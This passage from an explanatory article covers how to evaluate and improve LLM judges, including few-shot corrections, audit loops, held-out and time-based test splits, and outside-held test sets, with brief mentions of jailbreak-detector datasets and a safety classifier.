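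There is also evidence that corrections help on cases outside the judge's prompt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after examples from 20 labelled cases were added to its prompt. The test used only ten other cases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five examples per criterion to the prompts of four small judges and tested them on 44 cases. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three of them. The fourth showed no overall improvement, but its agreement rose sharply on one criterion and fell by 30 points on another, so an average can hide large changes.

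*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system in a working Meta product, where people and judge models both assess conversations between customers and business chatbots. Independent auditors check a sample, and their findings lead to corrected labels, clearer guidelines or a better judge. Reviewers and judges improved together over repeated audits. Luo and Gao say that the study was observational and that the auditors' own reference labels needed revision, so it does not prove that the loop caused the improvement. But the audit makes the result credible, because without it, real improvement would have looked the same as reviewers and judges drifting towards each other.

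Luo and Gao track Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) because the judge's flag rate changes by only that fraction of a real change in the violation rate. If the true violation rate in the invented example fell from 5% to 3%, the flag rate would fall by 1.5 points rather than 2. This holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same, so Luo and Gao re-estimate them after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the judge or the way auditors set the reference labels.

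### How to show that a judge has improved

A convincing comparison runs the old and new judges on the same unseen cases. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) gives a small example with a judge that scored news summaries. TruLens split 72 summaries into three equal groups, keeping summaries of the same article together. The first group was for finding mistakes and writing new instructions, the second for choosing between candidates, and the third for a single final test. The first candidate looked better on the first group but did worse on several measures in the second, so TruLens rejected it.

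In the final test, the new instructions reduced the average error from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when TruLens turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, false positives rose from two to four and kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.66. With 24 cases, either change could be due to chance. A developer who had not decided in advance which measure mattered could have reported whichever looked better.

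Counting the cases on which the two judges differ also helps. Suppose a new judge fixes 12 of the old one's mistakes and makes 4 new ones. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. Wahi's system raises a warning whenever the score on the development cases goes up and the score on the held-out cases doesn't, an easy check that any team can copy.

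Splitting cases by time is a harder test than splitting them at random. A developer might improve the judge on cases up to June and test it on cases from July, which shows whether the improvement holds for new users and new agent behaviour. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides a timestamped dataset for testing detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Both jailbreaks and ordinary requests change over time, but *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that most datasets for testing these detectors have no timestamps.

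The strictest way to keep the test set separate is to let outsiders hold it. Anthropic reports that after it revised Claude Code's classifier, Apollo Research re-tested the classifier on a held-out set that Anthropic had never had access to. This separation lasts only as long as the outsiders report scores and not the cases themselves.

None of these splits deals with every loop. A later part of the reviewer log, for example, still contains only what the judge flagged. The table shows which distortions each kind of test set avoids:

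| Test set | Reused corrections | Cases chosen by the judge | Reviewers who have learned its standards | Models trained on its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen part of the old reviewer log | Yes | No | No | No |
| Later part of the reviewer log | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Random audit of current traffic by the usual reviewers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same audit by people who never see the judge's verdicts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
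| A set held by outsiders | Yes | If they choose cases without the judge | If they have not worked with the judge | If it uses the current model's outputs |
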